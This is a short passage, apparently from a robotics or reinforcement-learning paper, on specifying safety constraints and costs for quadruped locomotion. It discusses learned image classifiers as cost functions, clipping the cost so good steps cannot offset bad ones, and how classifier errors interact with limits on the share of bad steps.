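SASD's list is probably the easiest to write for a real robot. Manufacturers publish joint and speed limits, and a sensor can check most of the conditions directly. A single measurement can also show whether a quadruped is upright. Writing a task reward for good running takes much more work, as the hand-written weights in the DoDont experiments showed. If that reward is poor, a minimum performance requirement based on it will allow poor gaits.

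Separate state variables are easy to get from a simulator but not from a camera. A robot that only has images would need a network to score each state, and DoDont's classifier or FoG's comparison of images with sentences could supply the cost. The lesson from URSA would still apply, because if p̂ is the score for good behaviour, a cost of 0.5 − p̂ lets good steps offset bad ones. Using max(0.5 − p̂, 0) prevents this.

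A limit also changes the effect of the network's mistakes. With a weight, a good running step that the network wrongly marks as bad gets a smaller reward. When the share of bad steps is limited instead, these mistakes count towards the total. If the network wrongly marks 3% of good running steps as bad, any limit below 3% rules out running, and the robot may have to stand still to comply.
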